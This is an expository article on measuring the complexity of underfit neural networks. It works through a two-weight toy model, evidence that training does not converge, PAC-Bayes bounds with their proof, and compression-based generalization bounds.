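# Measuring the complexity of neural networks whose training has not converged

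## What it means to measure a network before training has finished

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which is the network's average error on example data. The procedure has no built-in end point, so in practice people stop when the computing budget runs out or a preset schedule ends. Often, further training could still lower the loss, in which case the network is called underfit.

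A complexity measure assigns a trained network a number meant to express how complex the thing it has learned is. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, defines one such number, the learning coefficient, for weights at a minimum of the loss. PAC-Bayes theory and compression theory give upper bounds on error that hold for any weights, or for any distribution over weights. One can also compute the curvature of the loss at any weights. For an underfit network, some of these measures are undefined, and others give a number whose meaning is unclear.

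### Why anyone wants such a number

The loss alone doesn't show what a network has learned. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach a given loss by memorizing its training data, which takes up a relatively large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution that needs only a few. A measure that distinguished between the two would help predict how the network behaves on data unlike its training data.

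A network can get worse at a task even while its loss falls steadily. *Pythia* is a family of open language models whose developers released many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the 160-million-parameter model on a fixed sample of text, where the mean loss falls from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000, never rising from one checkpoint to the next. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on one forced-choice task drops below chance and then recovers. A complexity measure might also have missed this reversal, but the case shows that a loss curve alone is not enough to judge a network's abilities.

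Researchers also want to compare networks that have reached about the same loss by different routes. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs while varying the optimizer's step size, momentum and number of examples per step. Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but their estimated complexity differed, and the settings that gave lower complexity also gave higher accuracy on test images. A more theoretical use is in explaining why deep learning succeeds. Many people say that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data, a version of Occam's razor. This explanation requires a way to identify simple functions without first looking at test accuracy.

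Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which works for well-behaved models. Lau and colleagues recall the standard result that the code length needed to encode n data points with a whole class of models grows as an + b log n, where a is the lowest achievable loss and b, which measures complexity, is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, the number of weights is not a reliable measure of the information in them, because engineers can delete many weights from a trained network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, and keep much of the performance. The problem is even plainer for underfit networks, because the parameter count stays the same throughout training and so cannot describe what training did. Pythia 160M, for example, has 160 million parameters at random initialization, at step 1,000 and at step 10,000.

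### A model with two weights, and the terms it needs

A small example illustrates the definitions and can be reused in later calculations. Let the input x follow a standard normal distribution, and let the true relationship be y = 0.5·x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The model is y = a·b·x plus the same kind of noise, with weights a and b each between −1 and 1. It has two weights but only one quantity to learn, the slope ab.

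The population loss is the average, over the whole data distribution, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer:

L(w) = −E[log p(y | x, w)].

Here w stands for all the weights. The training loss, Lₙ(w), is the same average taken over the n training examples. Training lowers Lₙ directly, but statements about new data concern L.

The KL divergence is the average extra cost of using one probability distribution in place of another, measured in nats (with natural logarithms) or in bits. Between the true distribution q and the model's distribution it equals

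KL(q ‖ p_w) = E[log q(y | x) − log p(y | x, w)] = L(w) − H,

where H, the entropy of the noise in the truth, does not depend on the weights. Lowering the population loss and lowering this divergence therefore come to the same thing. In the two-weight model the divergence works out to ½(ab − 0.5)², and this quantity will go by the name of excess loss.

A local minimum is a weight setting with no lower loss anywhere in a small neighbourhood. Two derivatives of the loss help to recognize one. The gradient lists the slopes of the loss in each weight, here (ab − 0.5)·b for a and (ab − 0.5)·a for b. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the loss curves:

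Hessian = [ b², 2ab − 0.5 ; 2ab − 0.5, a² ].

At a local minimum in the interior of the weight space, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. A single negative eigenvalue therefore shows that the weights are not at such a minimum.

The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the network's output distribution responds to small changes in the weights. It is the average of the products of the slopes of log p, taken over outputs that the model itself generates:

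F(w) = E[∇log p(y | x, w) · ∇log p(y | x, w)ᵀ].

In the two-weight example, the Fisher matrix is [ b², ab ; ab, a² ]. Its determinant is zero everywhere because we can raise a and lower b without changing their product, and so without changing the model's predictions. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive in every direction at every point, and singular if either condition fails. Both the two-weight model and neural networks are singular.

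Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a network, or a network together with its data, under an agreed code. Any probability distribution p yields a code that spends about −log₂ p bits on an outcome, so likely outcomes get short codewords. Urdshals and colleagues work with a two-part code, in which a sender first transmits the model and then the data encoded with its help:

total length = length(model) + Σ log₂(1 / p(xᵢ)).

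A better model costs more to transmit and saves bits on each data point after that.

Nobody can transmit real-valued weights to infinite precision, so a description length needs a tolerance, which is an increase in loss (or a change in outputs) small enough to ignore. Let B be a ball of weights around a local minimum w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in B whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than the tolerance ε. Specifying that set within B takes −log₂(V(ε) / Vol(B)) bits. In the two-weight model, a tolerance of 0.005 nats allows every slope between 0.4 and 0.6. A smaller tolerance would allow fewer slopes and take more bits.

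Two networks from this model illustrate the two cases. The fitted network has a = b = 0.707, which gives it the true slope of 0.5 and an excess loss of zero. It is one point on a curve of solutions with zero excess loss, which also includes (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). The underfit network has a = b = 0.2, which gives it a slope of 0.04 and an excess loss of about 0.106 nats per example. Its gradient is (−0.092, −0.092), so increasing both weights slightly would reduce its loss.

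### Three conditions that all go by "not converged"

When people say that a network has not converged, they may mean that the gradient is not zero and the loss can still fall, that the weights are not at a local minimum, or that the network does not match the true distribution. The last can happen because no weights of the architecture match that distribution. For instance, if the truth in the example were changed to y = 0.5·x + 0.3·x² plus noise, a straight line through the origin could not fit the curve. The best slope would still be 0.5, and an excess loss of 0.135 nats would remain however long training ran.

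| Weights and truth | Gradient | Local minimum? | Do any weights match the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.2, truth 0.5x | (−0.092, −0.092) | no | yes |
| a = b = 0, truth 0.5x | (0, 0) | no, a saddle | yes |
| a = b = 0.707, truth 0.5x | (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| a = b = 0.707, truth 0.5x + 0.3x² | (0, 0) | yes | no |

At the origin the gradient is zero because the derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both weights are zero. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, so the loss rises along one diagonal and falls along the other. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and plain gradient descent started exactly there would never leave.

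In real networks, the loss can level off while the gradient remains nonzero. The best-known evidence is in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021), where Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet101 image classifier on ImageNet with the usual recipe and tracked the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. Whenever they held the step size constant, the loss levelled off while the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. They kept one run going at a fixed step size for 300 passes through the data and saw no clear progress after about the fiftieth. A language model, Transformer-XL, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10 the gradient did go to zero, so the finding applies to large tasks on which the model does not overfit.

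Their explanation is that the weights keep moving while the average loss along the path settles. They illustrate this with gradient descent on the function 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂. With a step size of 0.01 the path converges to a fixed point, but with 0.04 it ends up jumping among a few points indefinitely, so the gradient never vanishes. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) extends the idea to the learned function, some of whose properties can settle into a stable distribution even when the weights do not settle. If the gradient over the full training set is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the training loss, so a network can be stalled and still underfit, which is a slight problem for complexity measures.

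The gradient sizes that engineers log during training are a poor test of whether a network has converged. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens (word pieces) and found that the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. He traces the rise to an interaction between weight decay, normalization layers and the shrinking step size, and correcting the weight decay largely removes it. He also warns that when a model sees most of its data only once, the gradient on a small batch of examples is largely noise and need not approach zero even near a minimum. This objection doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the gradient over all the training data.

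A flat loss curve does not imply that the network is at a local minimum. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a network's loss plateaus for a while during training. In a representative case, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue on the plateau is about −0.005 and its largest is about 2.8, so the plateau is a saddle with a very shallow way out. The smallest eigenvalue becomes positive, at about 0.0001, only after the network has left the plateau and converged. A value that small is hard to estimate from batches of 512 examples, but the same change of sign occurs in all the settings tested.

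Measurements for language models are more recent and less extensive. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) extends the study of negative curvature to the Hessian of the population loss throughout pretraining, and compares its size with the largest positive curvature at the same checkpoint. Negative curvature that is small by this comparison can still make the quadratic approximation to the loss unstable at every positive step size, so the weights cannot be treated as if they were at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports an estimate for a far larger network, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, and finds extremely large negative eigenvalues on wikitext-2, a standard text collection. The paper describes the plot as only indicative, since it was made without knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model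 or on what data. A minimum is also specific to a particular loss, so steep descent directions on wikitext-2 do not show that the weights lie away from a minimum of the loss used in training.

Theory tends to assume that the truth is realizable, meaning that some choice of the network's weights reproduces it exactly. The main theorem of Urdshals and colleagues, which ties the length of a two-part code to the learning coefficient, requires this assumption. No one expects a transformer to reproduce the distribution of human text exactly. When the truth is not realizable, part of an underfit network's excess loss comes from stopping training early, and the rest comes from the architecture and would remain after more training. In the variant with the x² term, the network at (0.2, 0.2) has an excess loss of about 0.241 nats, of which 0.106 comes from stopping early and 0.135 from the architecture.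 Nobody knows the entropy H of text, so a reported loss of 2.677 can't be split this way.

### Stopping early is ordinary

*Apertus*, a family of fully open language models led by the Swiss institutions ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, is a useful example because its developers describe their training runs in unusual detail. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they stopped training the current release's 70-billion-parameter version early because the next project needed the machines. They trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, half the intended number, while the 8-billion-parameter version got about 4 trillion. The larger model ended up only slightly better than the smaller one at understanding images and audio. The developers attribute this partly to the early stop, since those abilities improve throughout training. The shortened run still included the full final phase,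 in which the step size shrinks.

*Apertus* (2025) reports that the team instead extended the previous generation's runs, from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, which their schedule allowed without any change. When the step size began to shrink, the loss curve of the 70-billion-parameter model did not bend downward as they had expected. Their main hypothesis is that the peak step size was too low and that the model "had not yet converged" on its latest data. Xu and colleagues later found that doubling the peak step size worked better, which fits the first part of the hypothesis but does not test the second. Nobody chose 9 trillion, 15 trillion or 2 trillion tokens because the loss had reached a minimum.

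*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) plots the validation loss of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, over a training run of 11 trillion tokens. Here too, the loss keeps falling through the last stretch as the step size decays.

Networks that have not converged differ in how much they can still improve. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) evaluates OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 samples of web text, and the model's loss drops sharply early in training and then gradually levels off. A late checkpoint may therefore be only slightly underfit and an early one severely so, and a complexity measure that is harmless on the late checkpoint could be misleading on the early one. How underfit a network appears also depends on which loss is used. During the first phase of training Apertus 1.5,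 which introduced images and audio, the loss on text rose slowly while the combined loss on all kinds of data held steady.

### What to ask of each measure

We can ask three questions about every measure of complexity. The first is whether it is defined for an underfit network, whose weights are not at a minimum of the loss. The second is which choices it depends on, such as a prior distribution over weights, a code, a tolerance, or which of several weight settings is used to represent the same function. The third is what claim it supports: an upper bound on the error, a ranking of two networks, or a statement that one of them has learned something simpler.

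The parameter count is an easy first case because it depends only on the architecture, so it is defined at any weights. But it is 2 for both the network at (0.2, 0.2) and the one at (0.707, 0.707), so we can't use it to support any claim about how they differ.

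## PAC-Bayes bounds: a guarantee for any distribution over weights

PAC-Bayes theory gives an upper bound on a network's error on new data, and one term in that bound measures complexity. Unlike the parameter count, this term changes when training moves the weights. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions over weights that the bound compares: a prior, fixed before seeing the data, and a posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. Bazinet's *Introduction to PAC-Bayes theory and its applications* dates the theory to David McAllester's work in 1998.

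### From a list of networks to a distribution over weights

A guarantee for a finite list of networks shows where the complexity term comes from. Suppose that an architecture allows only M different networks, and let a network's error be the fraction of examples it misclassifies. For one network picked in advance, the error on n independent training examples is unlikely to fall far below the error on the whole data distribution. The chance that this happens for at least one of the M networks is at most M times the largest chance for any single one. Statisticians call this argument the union bound. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list satisfies

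population error ≤ training error + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ).

In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) works through an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a lowest training error of 0.26. At 95% confidence the penalty is just under 0.062, so the error on new data is at most 0.322. He then considers a small neural network with 10,000-pixel images as input, 100 hidden units, and weights that can only be +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks, and with 10,000 training examples the formula gives a penalty of about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58). Either value makes the bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million examples the penalty alone would still be 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of guessing at random between two classes.

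Ordinary networks have real-valued weights, so M is infinite and the formula gives nothing at all. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior. Write R(w) for the population error of the network with weights w, r(w) for its training error, P for the prior and Q for the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, for all posteriors Q at once,

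E_Q[R(w)] ≤ E_Q[r(w)] + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

Here E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q, so the bound applies to a randomized network that draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the error lies between 0 and 1, and that the prior does not depend on those examples. Classification error always lies between 0 and 1, but the loss −log p from the previous section can be arbitrarily large, because a network can give the right answer a tiny probability. Extensions to unbounded losses exist, but they need further assumptions.

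McAllester's version for general sets of weights, which Alquier restates, has the same form as the bound above, but with a somewhat larger logarithmic term. Seeger and Langford later proved a tighter inequality, and Maurer improved it slightly. The bound above follows from Maurer's inequality.

### The proof, and where "all posteriors at once" enters

The proof begins with a single weight setting w, chosen without looking at the data. Its training error is an average of n independent outcomes whose mean is R(w), so the two numbers are usually close. A standard concentration inequality makes this precise:

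E_S[ exp( 2n(R(w) − r(w))² ) ] ≤ 2√n,

where E_S is the average over possible training samples. Since this holds for each w, it also holds on average over weights drawn from the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the two averages can change places:

E_S E_P[ exp( 2n(R(w) − r(w))² ) ] ≤ 2√n.

Next comes Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds its own mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the training sample satisfies

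E_P[ exp( 2n(R(w) − r(w))² ) ] ≤ 2√n/δ.

All of the theorem's uncertainty is in this line, and Q does not appear in it.

The last ingredient is a change of measure, which converts a statement about the prior into one about any other distribution. For every bounded function h of the weights and every Q,

E_Q[h(w)] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln E_P[ exp h(w) ].

To see why, let P_h be the prior reweighted in proportion to exp h(w). Writing out the definition gives KL(Q ‖ P_h) = KL(Q ‖ P) − E_Q[h(w)] + ln E_P[exp h(w)], and a KL divergence is never negative. Now set h(w) = 2n(R(w) − r(w))² and insert the bound from Markov's inequality:

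2n · E_Q[ (R(w) − r(w))² ] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root completes the proof.

The bound holds for all Q at once because the change-of-measure inequality involves no chance and holds for every Q. Once the training sample satisfies the line from Markov's inequality, the bound therefore holds for every posterior, including one chosen after studying the data. Alquier's proof of a related bound by Olivier Catoni uses the same idea by taking a supremum over all posteriors inside the average over samples, before applying Markov's inequality.

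The argument does not use gradients or require the weights to be at a minimum, so it holds even for an untrained network. Guedj (2019) emphasizes that the bounds hold for any distribution on hypotheses. Stopping training early therefore cannot invalidate the guarantee for an underfit network. A researcher can compute the bound at every checkpoint of a run using the same prior, and with probability 1 − δ all of these bounds hold simultaneously.

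### Small complexity, weak guarantee

The bound is valid at any weights but may be uninformative at some of them. In a task with ten equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 0.90. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term is only about 9 nats, and the KL divergence accounts for nearly all of the penalty. The training errors and KL values below are invented for illustration.

| Network | Training error | KL to the prior (nats) | Penalty | Ceiling on error |
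|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Q = P | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Underfit | 0.60 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Fitted | 0.02 | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The underfit network has the smaller KL term, so its weights are simpler under this prior, but the fitted network has the lower ceiling and therefore the better guarantee. Most of the underfit network's ceiling of 0.80 is training error, so the ceiling is not a measure of complexity.

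The untrained network is the extreme case, with Q = P and a KL divergence of zero for any architecture. The bound on its error is 0.91, close to the actual error of about 0.90. A complexity of zero is reasonable here because the weights contain no information from the data. But a low KL divergence alone doesn't show that a network has found a simple solution to the task, since it may not have found a solution at all.

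Maurer's inequality, a sharper form of the theorem, widens the gap between the two trained networks' ceilings. It bounds the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the training error as its probability and the other with the population error. The square-root formula simplifies this inequality and loses accuracy when the training error is near zero. Solving the original inequality numerically lowers the fitted network's ceiling from 0.43 to 0.34, but the underfit network's only from 0.80 to 0.78. Alquier points out that at zero training error the penalty in the sharper form shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. A classifier that still makes many training errors benefits little from this.

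### Why the posterior needs noise

The theorem applies to distributions over weights, while a checkpoint is a single setting w of the weights. Letting Q put all its probability on w works well when the prior P covers a finite list of M settings, but fails when P is continuous. In the finite case, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(w)), which is the length in nats of the codeword for w in a code built from the prior. With a uniform prior, this equals the ln M of the union bound. A continuous prior gives every single point a probability of zero, so the codeword length and the KL divergence are both infinite.

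The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the weights. Let Q be centred at the checkpoint w with standard deviation s in each of d weights, and let P be centred at a reference point w₀ with standard deviation σ. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) · [ s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ].

The first part grows with the distance between the checkpoint and the reference point. The second is zero when the noise is as wide as the prior and grows without limit as the noise shrinks towards zero. Widening the noise towards the prior's width therefore lowers the KL divergence, but it also changes the network's behaviour more and can raise the training error. The flatter the loss is around the checkpoint, the wider the noise can be before the training error rises, which links these bounds to measures of sharpness.

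The model with two weights illustrates the trade-off. We centre the prior at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5 and let a and b take any real value. The theorem as stated does not apply to this model because its squared-error loss is unbounded, but the KL divergence and the average excess loss under the noise are easy to calculate.

| Noise width s | Underfit (0.2, 0.2): KL | Underfit: excess loss | Fitted (0.707, 0.707): KL | Fitted: excess loss |
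|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.147 | 2.00 | 0.156 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.106 | 4.26 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 6.98 | 0.106 | 8.82 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.106 | infinite | 0 |

Noise as wide as the prior makes the fitted network slightly worse than the underfit one. At a width of 0.1 the fitted network is better again, but the KL divergence is about 2.3 nats larger. The KL divergence has no natural value for either network because it depends on the chosen noise width s, just as a description length depends on the chosen tolerance. However, the difference between the two networks' KL divergences is 1.84 nats at every finite width in the table, and it comes entirely from their different distances to the origin.

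For large networks, the second part of the formula is hard to keep small. Noise one tenth as wide as the prior adds about 1.8 nats per weight. For 471,000 weights the total is about 850,000 nats, which gives a penalty of about 2.8 with 55,000 training examples. A useful bound therefore requires noise almost as wide as the prior in most of the weights. For a long time nobody knew whether a trained deep network would still perform well with that much noise.

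### The first useful bounds for deep networks

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained small networks by minimizing the sum of the squared error and a KL divergence between distributions over weights, but they didn't compute a bound on error. John Langford and Rich Caruana computed one in 2001 for a network with two hidden units. For each trained weight, they searched for the largest change that raised the training error by no more than, say, 1%, and used that change to set the width of the noise on that weight. This method fails in large networks because changing a single weight often has no noticeable effect on the error, so the search doesn't show which weights matter.

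Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 55,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and made it a two-class task by grouping the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9. They trained fully connected networks of several sizes for 20 passes through the data, which brought the training error to 0.002 or less. Then they placed a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights, with a separate noise width for each weight, and adjusted its centre and widths for 200,000 steps to minimise the bound.

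Their prior was a Gaussian centred at the network's own random initialization, which is allowed because the initialization does not depend on the data. This gave much better bounds than a prior centred at zero. They also used the data to choose the prior's width. The theorem as stated does not hold for a prior chosen this way, so they restricted the width to a fixed list of values and used a union bound over the list to account for the choice. Each resulting bound holds with probability 0.965.

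| Network | Weights | KL (nats) | Test error with noise | Ceiling on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Two hidden layers of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

On the true labels, every bound was well below 0.5, the error rate of guessing. Dziugaite and Roy believed that these were the first explicit, non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They acknowledge that the bounds are still about five times the real error. Yet the two-layer network with 1,200 units per layer has seven times as many weights as the one with 300, and its KL divergence is only about 50% larger. The smallest KL divergence in the table averages 0.011 nats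 per weight. If each weight contributed equally and the centre of the distribution had not moved from the initialization, noise with about 80% of the prior's variance would produce that figure. Most of the weights in these networks can therefore vary almost as freely as they did before training.

The experiment with random labels is the strongest evidence for treating the KL divergence as a measure of complexity. Before noise is added to their weights, both networks with 600 hidden units fit their training data almost perfectly, one by learning about digits and the other by memorizing random labels. The KL divergence is 39 times larger for the network that memorized random labels.

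That factor partly reflects where the optimization stopped, though. At that point, the memorizing network had a noisy training error of 0.112 and a KL divergence of 201,131 nats. Dziugaite and Roy note that the ideal result would have been a training error of nearly 0.5 with a KL divergence close to zero, since the bound would then be far lower. Comparing KL values is more informative when the noisy networks have similar training errors.

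Dziugaite and Roy allowed the posterior's centre to move, and found this necessary for bounds as tight as theirs. On the true labels, the original weights remained well inside the final posterior, so the bound still described the neighbourhood of the trained network. But if the same procedure starts at a checkpoint whose loss can still fall, moving the centre amounts to more training, and the final KL divergence could belong to a considerably better network than the checkpoint. To measure the checkpoint itself, a researcher has to hold the centre fixed and optimize only the noise widths. The theorem permits this, but the resulting bound is looser.

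Fully optimizing the posterior Q would remove the checkpoint from the calculation. Catoni's bound has an adjustable constant λ, and its penalty is λ/(8n) + (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ))/λ. Alquier shows that for a given λ the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior in proportion to exp(−λ·r(w)), where r(w) is the training error at weights w. This posterior depends only on the prior, the data and λ. As λ grows, it moves away from the prior and concentrates on weights with low training error.

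### Tighter bounds since 2017

Alquier reports much tighter results from María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who obtained an error bound of 0.0279 on MNIST for networks with a test error of about 0.02. They built the prior on one part of the training data and evaluated the bound on the rest, so the KL divergence measures only how much the posterior differs from an already trained prior. Bazinet credits this result and the one from 2017 with showing that tight bounds are possible for deep networks.

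According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from a held-out test set. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes many standard applications of the theory to the weights of large language models as vacuous. Some researchers avoid this problem by bounding the error of a compressed copy of the network.

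A guarantee for a noisy or compressed copy of a network need not extend to the original, because nothing limits how much their errors may differ. Than and Phan (2025) raise this objection in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. Their bound divides the input space into regions and counts the training examples in each. For one large image classifier with a validation error of 0.2, it gives an upper limit of 0.3 on the error. The bound uses no prior over weights and no KL divergence, so it certifies the trained network without measuring the complexity of its weights.

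PAC-Bayes theory partly answers the complaint about noise. Alquier gives a bound for a single draw from the posterior, in which ln(q(w)/p(w)), the log ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the drawn weights, replaces the KL divergence. Someone can add the noise once, keep the resulting network and have a guarantee for it. The probability that the bound holds is then over both the training sample and the draw. The exact checkpoint still has no guarantee of its own.

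### Distance from a reference point

The KL divergence depends on the prior, so it can fairly be criticized as a distance from an arbitrary reference point. In the two-weight model, with noise of width 0.1 and a prior centred at (0, 0), the underfit network has a KL divergence of 2.42 nats and the fitted one has 4.26. Moving the prior's centre to (0.7, 0.7) changes these to 3.26 and 2.26, which reverses the order. Either prior is valid if it was chosen before seeing the data. When the prior is centred at the random initialization, as in the MNIST experiments, the distance term measures how far training has moved the weights and is zero at the start of every run.

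In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove this dependence for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature. The best guarantee any posterior can achieve with these bounds depends only on how the prior's probability is spread over levels of training error, not on how good and bad networks are arranged in weight space. A tight bound is therefore possible only if the prior already gives enough probability to networks with low training error, and the theory doesn't explain why a given prior should.

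The prior probability required can be extremely small. If Q is the prior restricted to some set of weights, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's prior probability, so a KL divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to a set with prior probability e^−5000. The prior doesn't need a low average error either. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with 500 training examples and two predictors, one always right on the training data and the other wrong half the time. A prior that splits its probability evenly between them has an average error of 0.25 and gives an error bound of 0.062. A prior that puts all its probability on a single predictor with an error of 0.1 gives a worse bound, 0.155, because the posterior can then include only that predictor.

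Defenders of PAC-Bayes can reply that every description length depends on a code, and that the prior is the code. This idea dates back at least to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp presented their method as a way to minimize the description length of the weights. Alquier explains that no prior suits every network because a prior's probabilities must sum to one, so giving more to some weights means giving less to others. On this view, any measure of complexity involves an arbitrary choice, and PAC-Bayes at least makes that choice explicit and requires people to commit to a prior before they see the data.

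In practice, KL divergences can be compared when they are computed under the same prior. Two checkpoints from the same run share an initialization, so a prior centred there applies to both, and their KL divergences can be compared at the same noise widths. If two runs start from different random initializations and each has a prior centred at its own starting point, a difference between their KL values may come from the priors.

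The reply also leaves a problem that no choice of noise width removes, because the code describes the weights, while people usually want to make claims about the function. With the prior centred at the origin and noise of width 0.1, the equivalent solutions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.5, 1) of the two-weight model have KL divergences of 4.26 and 4.76 nats. In a fully connected network, swapping hidden units within a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

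Dziugaite and Roy prove that the KL divergence between the distributions over functions is never larger than the KL divergence between the distributions over weights, and may be much smaller. If the prior treats all rearrangements of the hidden units alike, accounting for them can reduce the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so the reduction is at most about 3,240 nats, which is large compared with the divergence of 5,144 nats they measured for a network of that size. They found no tractable way to calculate the reduction, and centred the prior at the initialization partly because random starting weights already break these symmetries.

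## Compression: counting the bits needed to write the network down

PAC-Bayes bounds need noise in the weights because a continuous prior gives each individual weight setting zero probability. Compression bounds avoid this by fixing a code for writing networks down in bits. The networks that have a codeword can be listed, so each can have a positive prior probability. The guarantee then covers a single network with no noise in its weights.

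### The bound for a network with a finite code

Suppose no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. Then, by Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^−C(h) over all networks h is at most 1, where C(h) is the number of bits in the codeword of h. We can therefore use 2^−C(h) as the prior weight of h, which favours networks with short codewords.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give an elementary proof of the bound. For a network chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

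P( population error ≥ training error + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Now give every network its own margin t(h), chosen so that the right-hand side equals δ·2^−C(h). Solving for the margin gives

t(h) = √( (C(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

By the union bound, the chance that even one network on the list exceeds its margin is at most the sum of δ·2^−C(h), which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every network with a codeword of C bits satisfies

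population error ≤ training error + √( (C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the union bound for a list of M networks, except that the networks get unequal shares of δ. If the loss ranges over an interval of length Δ instead of 1, the penalty is Δ times as large.

Like the proof of the PAC-Bayes bound, this proof does not assume that training has reached a minimum, so the bound holds for every checkpoint of a run, as long as the choice of code does not depend on the data.

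Every network on a computer has a finite code, because computers store weights with limited precision. But without compression, the code is too long for the bound to be useful. AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, takes about 1.95 billion bits at 32 bits per weight. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, the penalty is about 23.

### What the bound gives for image classifiers

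*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) considers a hypothetical network that fits into 30 KiB (about 246,000 bits, or 170,000 nats) and correctly classifies 90% of the training images and 70% of the test images. With 1.28 million training images and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.26. Adding the training error of 0.10 gives an upper bound of 0.36 on the error on new images, close to the true value of 0.30.

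Their real network was more than ten times as large. They trained MobileNet, a classifier designed to be small, then compressed it to 452 KiB by pruning 67% of its weights and replacing the rest with values from a short codebook. Next, they added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. This saved another 102 KiB because many neighbouring networks perform equally well, so the code doesn't have to specify exactly one of them. At the resulting effective size of 350 KiB, the simple formula gives a penalty of 0.88. Adding the noisy network's training error of 0.35 brings the total above 1.

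Using Catoni's tighter inequality, Zhou and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 0.965 on the error, compared with 0.999 for random guessing among the 1,000 categories. If a prediction counts as correct when the right category is among the network's top five, the bound is 0.89. They also applied the code-length bound without noise to SqueezeNet, which other researchers had compressed to 0.47 MiB, and got 0.986. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a network with 431,000 weights had an effective compressed size of 6.23 KiB and an error bound of 0.46.

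Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are far from tight, but offer them as evidence that compressibility is related to good performance on new data. A further experiment supports this. They trained a 56-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 several times, giving random labels to a different share of the images each time, and every network reached perfect training accuracy. Removing half the weights barely reduced that accuracy in any of the networks, even the one trained on entirely random labels. When more weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster in the networks trained with more random labels.

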